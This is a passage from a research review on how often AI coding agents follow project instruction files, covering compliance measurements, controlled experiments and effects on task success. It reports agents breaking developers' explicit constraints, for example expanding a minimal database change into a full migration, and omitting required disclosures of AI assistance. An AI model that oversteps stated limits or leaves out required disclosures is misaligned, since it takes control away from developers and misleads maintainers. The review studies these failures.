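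The filter in step 6 matters because most of the scripts pass any commit in which they find no violations. Without it, a script that checks Java method names would pass a commit that only edits a README file. When tested on a commit with no relevant files, 62.3% of the accepted scripts passed it.

### How 14,902 candidates became 2,053 measurements

Each step removed some of the instructions:

| Stage | Instructions left | Share of candidates | Removed at this step |
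|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 14,902 | 100% | |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 69.3% | 4,578 that the file only implied or left unclear |
| Also actionable | 8,726 | 58.6% | 1,598 that prescribed no concrete action |
| Also observable | 6,552 | 44.0% | 2,174 that left nothing to check |
| With an accepted script | 4,123 | 27.7% | 2,429 without a script that met both conditions |
| Evaluated | 2,053 | 13.8% | 2,070 that no commit in the dataset could test |

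"Run the linter before committing" is explicit and actionable, but it fails the observability test. A linter checks code for style problems and likely mistakes, and if it finds nothing to fix, the commit looks the same whether or not the agent ran it. This step cut instructions about building and running the program the most, from 767 to 189. Yang and colleagues could check rules of this kind because they had the agents' command logs, which a public repository doesn't contain.

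The figure of 6,552 is probably too high. One researcher checked 84 snapshots by hand and found that the model had missed only one instruction and was usually right about whether a line was explicit or actionable. But its observability labels were correct only 85% of the time, and the errors were mostly instructions labeled observable that weren't. In the hand-checked sample, 27.7% of the genuine instructions met all three criteria, compared with 44.0% in the full set. At the sample's rate, roughly 4,000 instructions would have qualified. A script can still be written for an instruction wrongly labeled observable, but it then measures something other than compliance.

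Of the instructions that got no script, 57.3% failed because no script classified enough of the invented commits correctly, and another 41% because no second script agreed with the best one. Only 48 of the 99 security instructions got a script, and only 18 of those could be tested on any commit. The results therefore provide little evidence about the instructions where a violation could do the most damage.

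The final loss comes from a lack of relevant agent edits, regardless of how the instruction was written. A rule about configuration files can have a good script, but compliance can't be measured if no agent changed a configuration file while that version of the rule was in force. The remaining rules are mostly about visible properties of code and documentation, in file types that agents often edit.

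### Always or never

The 59.8% is an average over instructions, so a rule with one relevant commit counts as much as a rule with a hundred. Voria and colleagues ran 18,594 checks in total, but the median instruction had only three relevant commits, and 540 instructions had just one, so their rates could only be 0% or 100%.

The small number of commits per instruction explains only part of the always-or-never pattern. If agents had an independent 60% chance of following any instruction in any commit, at most about 9% of the instructions with five or more commits would be followed always or never. The actual share in that group was 86.2%, not much below the 91.7% for all instructions. The researchers conclude that agents usually follow a given instruction either consistently or not at all. A team whose agent follows some instructions therefore can't assume that it follows the others.

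However, the measurement can also produce the same verdict for every commit. A script receives the full text of each changed file before and after the commit, but no list of the lines that changed, so in effect it checks the finished file. If a Java file already contained `get_user` before the agent edited it, the script may fail every commit that touches the file, even if each method the agent wrote is in camelCase. A file in which people had already named everything correctly would pass just as consistently. Leaving out instructions with few commits doesn't remove this problem, because the same script checks every commit for a given instruction. Successive commits also often belong to the same piece of work. Some of the clear pattern in the data may therefore come from the files and scripts rather than from the agents.

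### What a score of zero can mean

For 766 instructions, no relevant commit passed. The obvious explanation is that agents ignored these rules, but the script may also have been wrong.

One of the researchers compared 94 accepted scripts with the instructions they were supposed to check and found that only 67 (71.3%) checked them faithfully. The most common fault was treating an example as the rule. If the instruction was "Name each test file after its module, for example `test_orders.py`", a faulty script might require every commit to contain a file called `test_orders.py`. Almost every commit would then fail, even if the agent had named its tests correctly.

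If 28.7% of the scripts behind the results were wrong, as in the sample, the share of correctly measured instructions that scored zero could be anywhere from about 12% to about 52%. The low figure assumes that every wrong script gave a score of zero, and the high figure assumes that none did. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide enough that the reported 37.3% scoring zero is weak evidence about agents.

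An instruction can also score zero because it was irrelevant to the commits. The filter checks only the type of file, so it might apply "New API endpoints need an integration test" to any commit that touches a Python file, including one that fixes a typo in a comment. A script that looks for a new integration test would then fail the commit, although the agent had added no endpoint.

The way the researchers found agents' commits could even guarantee a low score for one kind of rule. They identified Claude Code's commits by the line naming Claude as a co-author. If a project tells Claude to omit that line, the commits in which it obeys can't be identified this way, so the data include only those in which it disobeys. The researchers don't report how many instructions were of this kind.

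Other errors make agents look more compliant than they are. A permissive script passes an irrelevant commit that gets through the filter, and existing code that follows a rule can hide a violation in the agent's own code. Voria and colleagues also acknowledge that scripts with a hardcoded example lower measured compliance and that they can't estimate the net effect, so the true average could be higher or lower than 59.8%. They call their figure for non-compliance a floor because of the errors that inflate compliance, but that claim is too strong given the errors in the other direction.

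Even a correct pass doesn't show that the instruction had any effect. An agent that writes Java would probably use camelCase without being told to, since that is the usual style in the language. The researchers had no commits from the same agents without the file, so they couldn't tell whether agents were following the instructions or doing what they would have done anyway. Instructions can make a large difference. In the controlled tests of *TellOnce* (2026), agents satisfied 31.6% of users' preferences without seeing any rules and 55.0% when they saw all of them.

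The spot check compared the scripts with the instructions but did not check the scripts' verdicts against real commits. Reading a random sample of the failed commits by hand would take a modest amount of work and would show how many of the zeros come from wrong scripts, irrelevant rules, or agents disobeying the instructions.

### Differences between categories and agents

The table gives the compliance rates for the categories with at least 40 evaluated instructions.

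| Category | Instructions evaluated | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

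Comparing every pair of categories takes 153 comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. Four differences remained significant after a correction for this. Agents complied less often with instructions about the development process, such as how to format commit messages, than with those about implementation details, documentation, or building and running the program. They also complied less often with instructions about testing than with those about implementation details.

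As a sensitivity check, Voria and colleagues repeated the analysis using only instructions with at least three relevant commits, and again with at least five. Only the difference between implementation details and testing remained significant both times. Development process still had the lowest mean among the categories with enough data, but the stricter thresholds left it with 14 and then 7 instructions, too few to confirm the difference.

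The testing difference is small. If we picked one instruction at random from each category, the implementation rule would be only 15 percentage points more likely than the testing rule to have the higher rate. The difference may also partly reflect judging each commit separately, since the median commit in the study changed a single file. An agent that commits a new function and then commits its tests a minute later has followed the rule "add tests for new code", but a script that checks each commit alone could mark the first as a violation. Naming and formatting rules don't have this problem, because a single file is enough to check them. Judging whole pull requests would show how much of the difference remains.

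Copilot had a mean compliance rate of 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code held up in the sensitivity check. Its lead over Codex did not hold up, although the gap was no smaller, and only 117 of the evaluated instructions were for Codex.

These figures don't reliably show which agent follows instructions best, because each agent had different instruction files, in different projects and languages, and the researchers didn't adjust for the mix of categories. Copilot's commits might also be easier to measure, if they come from its own account and commits that list Claude as co-author include changes by a person too.

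### What reviewers ask agents to change

Code review offers evidence that doesn't depend on generated scripts, because people who know a project's conventions judge whether a change breaks them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 to 567 that the same developers made in the same projects without it.

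Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Of the merged ones, 45.1% of those made with Claude Code had further changes after the first submission. The researchers sorted these changes by type, and one pull request could have several:

| Type of change | Share of the 214 revised pull requests |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 29.0% |
| Restructuring code | 27.1% |
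| Code style | 23.4% |
| Housekeeping, such as version numbers and release notes | 21.0% |

Style changes included renaming things to fit the project's conventions, correcting formatting and removing unused imports, which are untidy in any project. They affected 50 of the 475 merged pull requests, about one in ten. The housekeeping changes resemble the changelog entry that He and colleagues' agent left out in Jinja.

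Voria and colleagues cite this work as evidence that agents' pull requests need substantial revision because agents don't follow project conventions. The comparison with human pull requests only weakly supports this claim. Developers also revised 41.5% of the merged pull requests made without Claude Code, and the 3.6-point difference wasn't statistically significant. Watanabe and colleagues didn't classify the revisions to the human pull requests, so we can't tell from their data whether agents break conventions more often than human developers do. They recommend putting style rules and architectural constraints in a CLAUDE.md file, but didn't test whether that reduces revisions.

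Rejections are even less informative. Maintainers closed one of the Claude Code pull requests because it bypassed the project's own way of serializing data (converting it for storage or transfer), a clear breach of convention. But 59 of the 92 rejections came with no explanation. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by several agents and found a visible technical failure, such as a failing test, in 35.7%. Another 31.2% had problems such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no identifiable reason. Among 306 rejected bug fixes in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), the most common reason was that the fix was no longer relevant, often because nobody had worked on it for a long time.

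Some rejections do involve a written rule. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found pull requests that maintainers rejected because the contributor hadn't signed the project's license agreement. An agent could learn of this requirement from an instruction file, but a person would presumably still have to sign.

In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) sorted about 19,000 review comments by theme. Style and formatting accounted for 10.3% of the comments, while 38.5% were about whether the code worked or what it should do. The study had no separate theme for comments about conventions other than style, such as requests to use an existing function or follow the pattern in another module.

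Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, came closer to measuring these. A program searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests for names of existing functions, files and other items that the pull request hadn't touched, and found them in 6.5% of the comments. In one example, a reviewer pointed out that the project more commonly used a different version of the function the agent had documented. The program misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, the share was 4.3% for comments on the humans' pull requests, but the program seems to miss more references there, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

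Farrag also checked whether the repository had an instruction file that the pull request's agent reads. In a repository of average size, the odds that a review comment pointed to outside code were 1.34 times as high when such a file was present (95% interval 1.06 to 1.70). This is the opposite of what one would expect if the files gave agents the knowledge that reviewers otherwise have to supply. The file probably didn't cause the increase, as maintainers who write one may also review more carefully. Still, the data provide no evidence that instruction files reduce the number of these comments.

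Any count based on comments misses conventions that nobody mentions. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 79.27% of the agent pull requests in a recent version of AIDev merged without any comment or review from someone else. Among agent pull requests that were reviewed, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that AI agents alone reviewed 57.63% and humans alone reviewed 8.08%. An agent reviewer may miss the same unwritten conventions as the agent that wrote the code.

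Developers also correct agents while the agents are still working. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search the logs of 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. In 38.33% of the episodes, the agent had broken a constraint the developer had explicitly stated. For example, one agent turned a minimal database change into a full migration. In 26.95%, the agent had misunderstood what the developer wanted, often because the request did not specify something important.

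Developers in these logs therefore complained more often about agents breaking stated constraints than about agents misjudging their intent. Such breaches may not be more common, though, because developers are more likely to object when an agent ignores a plain instruction than when it makes a slightly wrong guess that they can easily fix by hand. Tang and colleagues also included constraints from anywhere in the conversation and didn't count those in instruction files separately.

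Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. The share of episodes that involved broken constraints rose, while the share that involved faulty code or a wrong diagnosis of the project fell. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than it rewards respect for a developer's constraints, because tests can measure whether code works, but respect for constraints is harder to score. The logs aren't enough to confirm this, since the mix of tools and tasks changed over the same period.

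## Controlled tests of compliance with project rules

Experiments can separate the effect of a rule from an agent's usual habits, which Voria and colleagues could not do because they had only existing commits. Experimenters can test a rule that agents never follow by chance, or compare runs with and without the rules. In one experiment, the length of the instruction file had no detectable effect on whether agents followed a simple rule, but compliance fell as agents wrote more functions. In another, which used 823 policies from real projects, agents broke about 43% of the policies that applied to their work, although most of their patches passed the tests.

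### One rule in 1,650 sessions

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave Claude Code an instruction file with a rule to begin the body of every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. The reason given in the file was that an internal audit system required the marker. After each session, a program checked every function the agent had written or changed, 16,050 in all. No agent would add this comment by accident, and none of the 1,669 functions from sessions without an instruction file had it.

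The experiment had a factorial design, which tests combinations of several features. This can show the effect of each feature and whether two features interact, for example whether a rule in the middle of a file is easier to miss when the file is long. McMillan varied file length (four settings), the rule's position (five), the number of instruction files (three) and whether a second file contradicted the rule (two). Testing every combination would have taken 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 conditions, so McMillan chose 23 and added one without an instruction file.

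Most comparisons started from the same reference condition, a 250-line CLAUDE.md with the rule at the top, no other files and no contradiction. Other conditions changed one or two of these features. Each condition had 50 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten for each of five programming tasks in a TypeScript project. The other 450 sessions used a second project or other models.

The table shows the share of functions that had the comment. The last column gives the probability of differences at least this large if the feature had no effect.

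| Feature | Settings | Compliance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% | 0.16 |
| Position | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% | 0.83 |
| Files | CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md, with two further files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% | 0.19 |
| Contradiction | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% | 0.76 |

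None of the four features had a detectable effect, alone or in combination. For length and contradiction, McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". They favored no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction.

The evidence on position and number of files is weaker. Compliance was 5.9 percentage points lower with the rule at the bottom than at the top, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points, so the true drop could be almost 12 points. McMillan's claim that the design rules out effects above about six points for either feature is therefore too strong.

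The result for contradictions is surprising, given Anthropic's warning about them. The contradictory instruction in AGENTS.md was to keep function bodies clean and put comments only above functions. Agents may have read this as general style advice and the `@tracked` rule, which had a specific purpose, as an exception. Two equally specific rules might produce a different result.

### Long files and many rules

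McMillan's result is evidence that length alone, up to 500 lines, does not make an agent miss a simple rule, although developers often hear that agents ignore long instruction files. Anthropic recommends a limit of 200 lines, and a HumanLayer blog post cited by McMillan suggests about 300. The shortest file McMillan tested had the lowest compliance, though the difference could be chance. The experiment didn't cover files of 5,000 lines, which some repositories have.

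A more important limit is that McMillan measured compliance with only one rule. The other lines were filler on the topics that real instruction files usually cover. With a real file, an agent may have to apply several rules in a single edit. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found rules about the code in 88.7% of the repositories it surveyed, about the workflow in 85.4% and about the agent's behavior in 79.3%. According to *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), compliance drops quickly as such rules accumulate, because each one applies to everything the agent produces. McMillan's experiment doesn't contradict this, since following one rule in a 500-line file is much easier than following two hundred.

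*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que et al., 2026) gave agents 25 to 35 rules at a time, spread across the system prompt, project files, user messages, and tool and skill descriptions. The 12 models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that the researchers could score. No condition had fewer rules, so the experiment can't show how many failures came from the number of rules.

The study does show that a model's defaults affect how well it follows rules. The researchers identified rules that went against what models normally do, partly by running tasks without the rule. Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on these rules than it did overall. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found a similar gap of 9.3 points for rules that conflict with a model's habits.

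The exact percentages in Harness-IF are uncertain because a language model was involved in about 87% of the verdicts. When a second model re-judged a sample, the two models agreed in only 62.1% of the cases where both reached a verdict.

Huang and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which two sources gave opposite style rules, using four pairs of rules. Nine older models gave project files about the same priority as system prompts and user messages, and gave all three priority over tool and skill descriptions. In OctoBench, by contrast, every model favored the user's request over the project file. Both studies suggest that priority depends on the content of the rules as well as where they appear.

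### Compliance over a session

The largest effect McMillan measured was within sessions. With each additional function an agent wrote, the odds that it added the comment fell by 5.6% on average (odds ratio 0.944, 95% interval 0.937 to 0.951). Odds are the probability of complying divided by the probability of not complying. If an agent has a 70% chance of adding the comment to one function, its odds are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. Ten functions later, the odds would be 2.33 × 0.944¹⁰ = 1.31, or a 57% chance.

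The actual decline was much less regular. The odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function when agents built an analytics dashboard and by 4.5% when they reorganized a sidebar, but showed no overall trend when they added a login system. About two thirds of the sessions had at least one omission, and the first typically came at the fourth function. Agents still marked 55% of the functions after their first omission, so they hadn't simply forgotten the rule.

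The type of function may explain some of the decline. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% for functions 16 to 23, while compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout. Functions written late in a session also differed from early ones in size and other features. Agents may have written the main functions first and been less likely to mark the small helpers that followed. McMillan noticed the decline only after looking at the data, so it needs a dedicated test. However, it also appeared in the second project and with Claude Opus 4.6.

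Compliance varied more between tasks than between files. Agents marked 84.4% of functions when they created a button but only 45.1% when they reorganized the sidebar. A team that tests a rule on one kind of task may therefore misjudge how well its agent follows the rule on others.

Each of McMillan's sessions had only one user message. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations, in which agents built 100 software projects over about seven user messages each. The constraints came from a policy file, such as CLAUDE.md, and from the messages. The researchers checked an average of 13 constraints after each message. The table shows four of the 11 models, all running in Claude Code.

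| Model | Constraints met, messages 1–2 | Constraints met, messages 9–10 | All constraints met, messages 1–2 | All constraints met, messages 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 49.7% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

This decline may have causes other than the length of the conversation. Each message added or changed at most two constraints, so most of the 13 must have carried over from earlier messages, and the list presumably grew. A longer list is harder to satisfy in full, even for an agent that forgets nothing. Also, only some of the projects had nine or ten messages, and those projects may have been harder from the start.

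Compliance with the policy file declined less than compliance with constraints from the user's messages. One reason could be how harnesses handle long sessions. When a conversation no longer fits in the model's context, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports that the harness then re-reads the root instruction files but doesn't restore anything that was only in the conversation. A user who wants a rule to last through a long session is therefore probably better off putting it in the file. Wen and colleagues also found that agents had more trouble with a constraint that replaced an earlier one than with an entirely new one.

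Agents can stay on task over very long sessions and still miss some rules. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spent hours building browser games, with around a thousand model calls and several compactions per game. Late in a run, they were still building the game the user had asked for, but they sometimes departed from their own plan or broke a rule about how to work. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its plan in 91.4% of sampled steps in the last quarter of a run, down from 100%, though nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal.

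### How the wording changes compliance

McMillan kept the wording of the rule fixed. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, varied it, using nearly the same marker in Python. They added the rule as the last line of real instruction files for 86 tasks from ten repositories, and counted a session as compliant only if every new or changed function had the comment. They compared four versions:

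- Direct: add the comment to every function you add or modify.
- With a reason: the same, because an audit system uses the marker.
- Conditional: if you add or modify a function, add the comment.
- Prohibition: never add or modify a function without the comment.

| Model | Harness | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
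| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | qwen-code | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | qwen-code | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Wording changed Sonnet 5's compliance by 54 points, far more than any change to the file did in McMillan's experiment. For Opus 5, the difference between the direct rule and the prohibition wasn't statistically significant. Wording had a detectable effect on three models, and all three complied less with the conditional version than with the direct one. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest this is because an agent first has to notice that the condition applies. Adding a reason lowered compliance for Sonnet 5 and raised it for gpt-oss-120b, so a team that uses different agents can't assume that one wording suits them all.

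The prohibition in Tsuchida and colleagues' experiment is unusual because it requires an action through a double negative, "never do A without B". Most prohibitions, such as "never edit generated files", ask the agent to leave something alone. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* also suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", perhaps because the model has to suppress code it would normally write. But in Harness-IF, agents broke 20.8% of the rules that banned or capped something and 23.8% of those that required an action or set a minimum. Teams have good reason to avoid the double negative, but the evidence that ordinary prohibitions are harder to follow is weak. Tsuchida and colleagues also tested only one wording of each style, so some of the differences may come from the particular sentence.

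### Real policies in 8,000 runs

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Truong, Goh et al., 2026) tests whether agents follow the rules that projects write for their contributors. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, draws on 12 Python projects, including Django and SymPy. Claude Opus 5 extracted 1,759 policies from the projects' documentation, and the researchers kept the 823 that were mandatory and that a program could check from a record of the agent's work. For example, SymPy limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, and Django requires a particular test function for true-or-false checks.

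Opus 5 then wrote a checking program for each policy. Each program first checks whether the policy applies to anything the agent did, then whether the agent complied. It examines the commands the agent ran as well as the final code, so it can detect, for example, when an agent commits its work without running the tests.

The agents worked on 500 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing, and had to produce a commit and a pull request description as well as a patch. Four models ran in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. In the "native" setting, the prompt linked to the project's online guidelines and told the agent to read them first. In the "consolidated" setting, it told the agent to read a local file that listed the policies. This makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 500 = 8,000 runs, which the researchers scored in three ways:

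- Triggering rate: the share of a project's policies that applied to what the agent did.
- Compliance rate: the share of those policies that the agent followed, leaving out any that the program couldn't decide.
- Resolve rate: the share of issues for which the patch passed the tests.

Suppose a project has 100 policies. One agent writes a one-line commit message and no pull request description. This triggers 6 policies and the agent follows all 6, so its triggering rate is 6% and its compliance rate is 100%. Another agent writes a full commit message, a description and a release note. This triggers 24 policies and the agent follows 23, so its rates are 24% and 96%. The first agent looks more compliant only because it did less. Neither rate depends on whether the patch works, which the resolve rate measures.

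| Model | Harness | Compliance, native | Compliance, consolidated | Resolved, native | Resolved, consolidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | mini-SWE-agent | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.6% | 77.6% |
| | OpenHands | 55.3% | 67.5% | 86.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 53.9% | 65.3% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| | OpenHands | 56.3% | 66.8% | 78.4% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 61.3% | 67.7% | 93.4% | 92.6% |
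| | OpenHands | 63.8% | 71.2% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 55.9% | 56.9% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| | OpenHands | 57.2% | 62.4% | 76.2% | 74.2% |

The triggering rate was about a quarter throughout. Giving agents a list of policies raised compliance by about nine points on average and barely changed the resolve rate, so they didn't have to trade working code for compliance.

Agents often broke the project's policies even when their patches passed the tests. On average, 22.6 policies applied to each run with a working patch, and the agent broke 7.7 of them in the native setting and 6.6 in the consolidated one. About half of these violations were visible only in the record of the agent's actions, so a reviewer who looked only at the code would have missed them.

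Agents in the native setting often worked without the policy text. They tried to open the guidelines in only 28.9% of runs, although the prompt included an instruction to do so, and received any policy text in 12.6%. In the consolidated setting, they opened the file in 91.6% of runs, and nearly all of its text reached the model, but they still broke about a third of the policies that applied. Kimi K2.5 in mini-SWE-agent opened the file in only 42.6% of runs, which probably explains why its compliance rose by just one point.

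Two reviewers examined 150 of the checking programs and accepted an estimated 87% as accurate. Many of the programs only approximated the rule they checked. For example, one tested whether commit messages were in the past tense by looking for verbs that end in "-ed" or appear on a list of irregular forms. Using only the exact checks changed measured compliance by at most 4.7 points.

The age of the tasks may have lowered the scores. The policies come from documentation the researchers collected in August 2026, but SWE-bench Verified dates from 2024 and starts each task from the code as it was before the fix. An agent that copied the surrounding code could therefore break a rule the project adopted later.

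### Which policies agents broke

Results varied widely by type of policy. The table gives averages for the four models in OpenHands. The "specialized changes" category covers changes such as retiring an old function, which bug fixes rarely involve.

| Type of policy | Triggering rate, native | Compliance, native | Compliance, consolidated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted contributions | 93.2% | 20.6% | 30.7% |
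| Pull request and release information | 37.5% | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Code quality | 82.5% | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Documentation | 6.0% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Git and commits | 55.7% | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Tests | 26.4% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Specialized changes | 1.2% | 72.8% | 69.3% |
| Language and framework style | 25.4% | 84.2% | 85.9% |

Compliance with commit rules rose by 27 points when agents had the list. These rules are often simple but hard to guess. Django, for example, requires commit messages in the past tense with a period at the end, while most projects do the opposite. Compliance with style rules was already high without the list and hardly changed with it, probably because models write conventional Python by default. Writing a rule down seems to help most when the rule is easy to apply and differs from the model's default. The figure for code quality is less reliable because the programs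 could determine compliance for only about 27% of the triggered policies in that category.

Policies on AI-assisted contributions made up 4% of the 823 rules, but they applied to nearly every run and agents usually broke them. They account for about 40% of all violations in the native setting, as calculated from the published counts. Without them, average compliance in that setting would be about 67% instead of 57%.

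Some of these violations were unavoidable. Eighteen of the 823 checks, most of them in this category, concern a human contributor, for example by requiring a person to certify that they have read and understood the change. No person took part in the runs, so agents could not pass these checks when they applied. An agent that certified this itself would have made a false statement.

Agents could have complied with the disclosure rules, however, and they often left out the required statement even after reading the list. OpenHands's standard system prompt already tells agents to disclose AI assistance in pull request descriptions they post, but native compliance in this category was only about five points higher in OpenHands than in mini-SWE-agent. The agents may not have applied that instruction because they only wrote the pull request as text in their final reply and never posted it.

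## Whether instruction files help agents finish tasks

When Truong and colleagues gave agents a list of a project's policies, the agents complied more often but resolved about as many issues as before. Three other studies ran agents on the same tasks with and without an instruction file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) found that files raised costs by about 20% without significantly changing how many tasks agents solved. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang et al., 2026) found that an agent worked faster with a file, but didn't test whether the code worked. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect on correctness. These results conflict only on cost. None of the three studies measured whether the code was what the maintainers wanted, which passing tests doesn't reliably show.

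| Study | Models | Tasks | Effect on success | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 138 from 12 repositories, and 300 from SWE-bench Lite | None significant | About 20% higher |
| Lulla and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 124 from 10 repositories | Not tested | Median time 28.6% lower |
| Khatri | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 | 17 from 3 repositories | None measurable | Little overall change |

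### Generated files and developers' files

The popular projects in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller relative of SWE-bench Verified, had no instruction files, so Gloaguen and colleagues built a second benchmark, CtxBench, from pull requests in 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written them. Each agent attempted each CtxBench task once without a file, once with the developers' file and once with a file the agent had generated using its harness's recommended setup command. On SWE-bench Lite, they could compare only generated files with no file. An agent solved a task if its code passed every test.

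| Model | Lite, no file | Lite, generated | CtxBench, no file | CtxBench, generated | CtxBench, developers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

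Generated files lowered average success by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite and two points on CtxBench, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21). The paper first appeared in February 2026, and the revised version doesn't support the claim in early summaries that instruction files reduce success. One such summary, in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026), cites a drop of about 3% for generated files.

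Based on the p-value, the true effect of developers' files on CtxBench could be anything from a loss of about one percentage point to a gain of about six, so the result doesn't show that files have no effect. Most of the observed gain came from the weakest model, Qwen3-30B-Coder, whose success rate rose by 7.9 points with the developers' file. The other three models gained half a point on average, and one of them, Sonnet, did slightly worse.

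Agents' success rates averaged 4.2 percentage points higher with developers' files than with generated ones (p = 0.038). The paper's introduction gives this advantage as 7%, which is probably the relative difference, since 4.2 is about 7% of 57.8. The result is also fragile, because a simple correction for the researchers' four comparisons of success rates would raise the p-value to about 0.15.

A plausible reason for the difference is that generated files mostly repeat what the agent can read elsewhere. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues generated the files as before, then deleted the repositories' other documentation, including the example code. They left out Claude Code to save money. The generated files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. So a summary of the repository can be useful, but usually the agent can already read the documentation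 it summarizes.

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) supports this explanation. Its agents could read the project's source code, and extra documentation didn't help them fix issues in any of five settings. In one comparison of 58 tasks, agents solved 33 when given only the issue, 30 when also given retrieved documentation, and 29 when also given a compact description. These differences could be due to chance.

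An instruction file is a poor substitute for code the agent can't see. Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, had two models write AGENTS.md files for five tiny Python libraries, using every combination of five kinds of content, such as function descriptions and testing instructions. Each model then rebuilt the libraries using only one of its own files at a time. About 13% of GPT-5.4's versions passed all the original tests, and none of Gemma 4's did. Including more kinds of content didn't reliably help. Although the models could see the finished code when they wrote the files, they usually left out something the tests depended on.

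For the CSV application, a setup command could accurately describe `app/exports/` and the test folder. It couldn't record that the maintainers dislike the current error handling and plan to replace it, unless someone had written that down. Developers' files can contain this information, but the success rates don't show whether it explains the files' advantage.

### How files change what agents do

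Agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment didn't benefit from the instruction files, even though they acted on them. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and less than 0.05. Projects whose files mention a tool are also more likely to be set up for it, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

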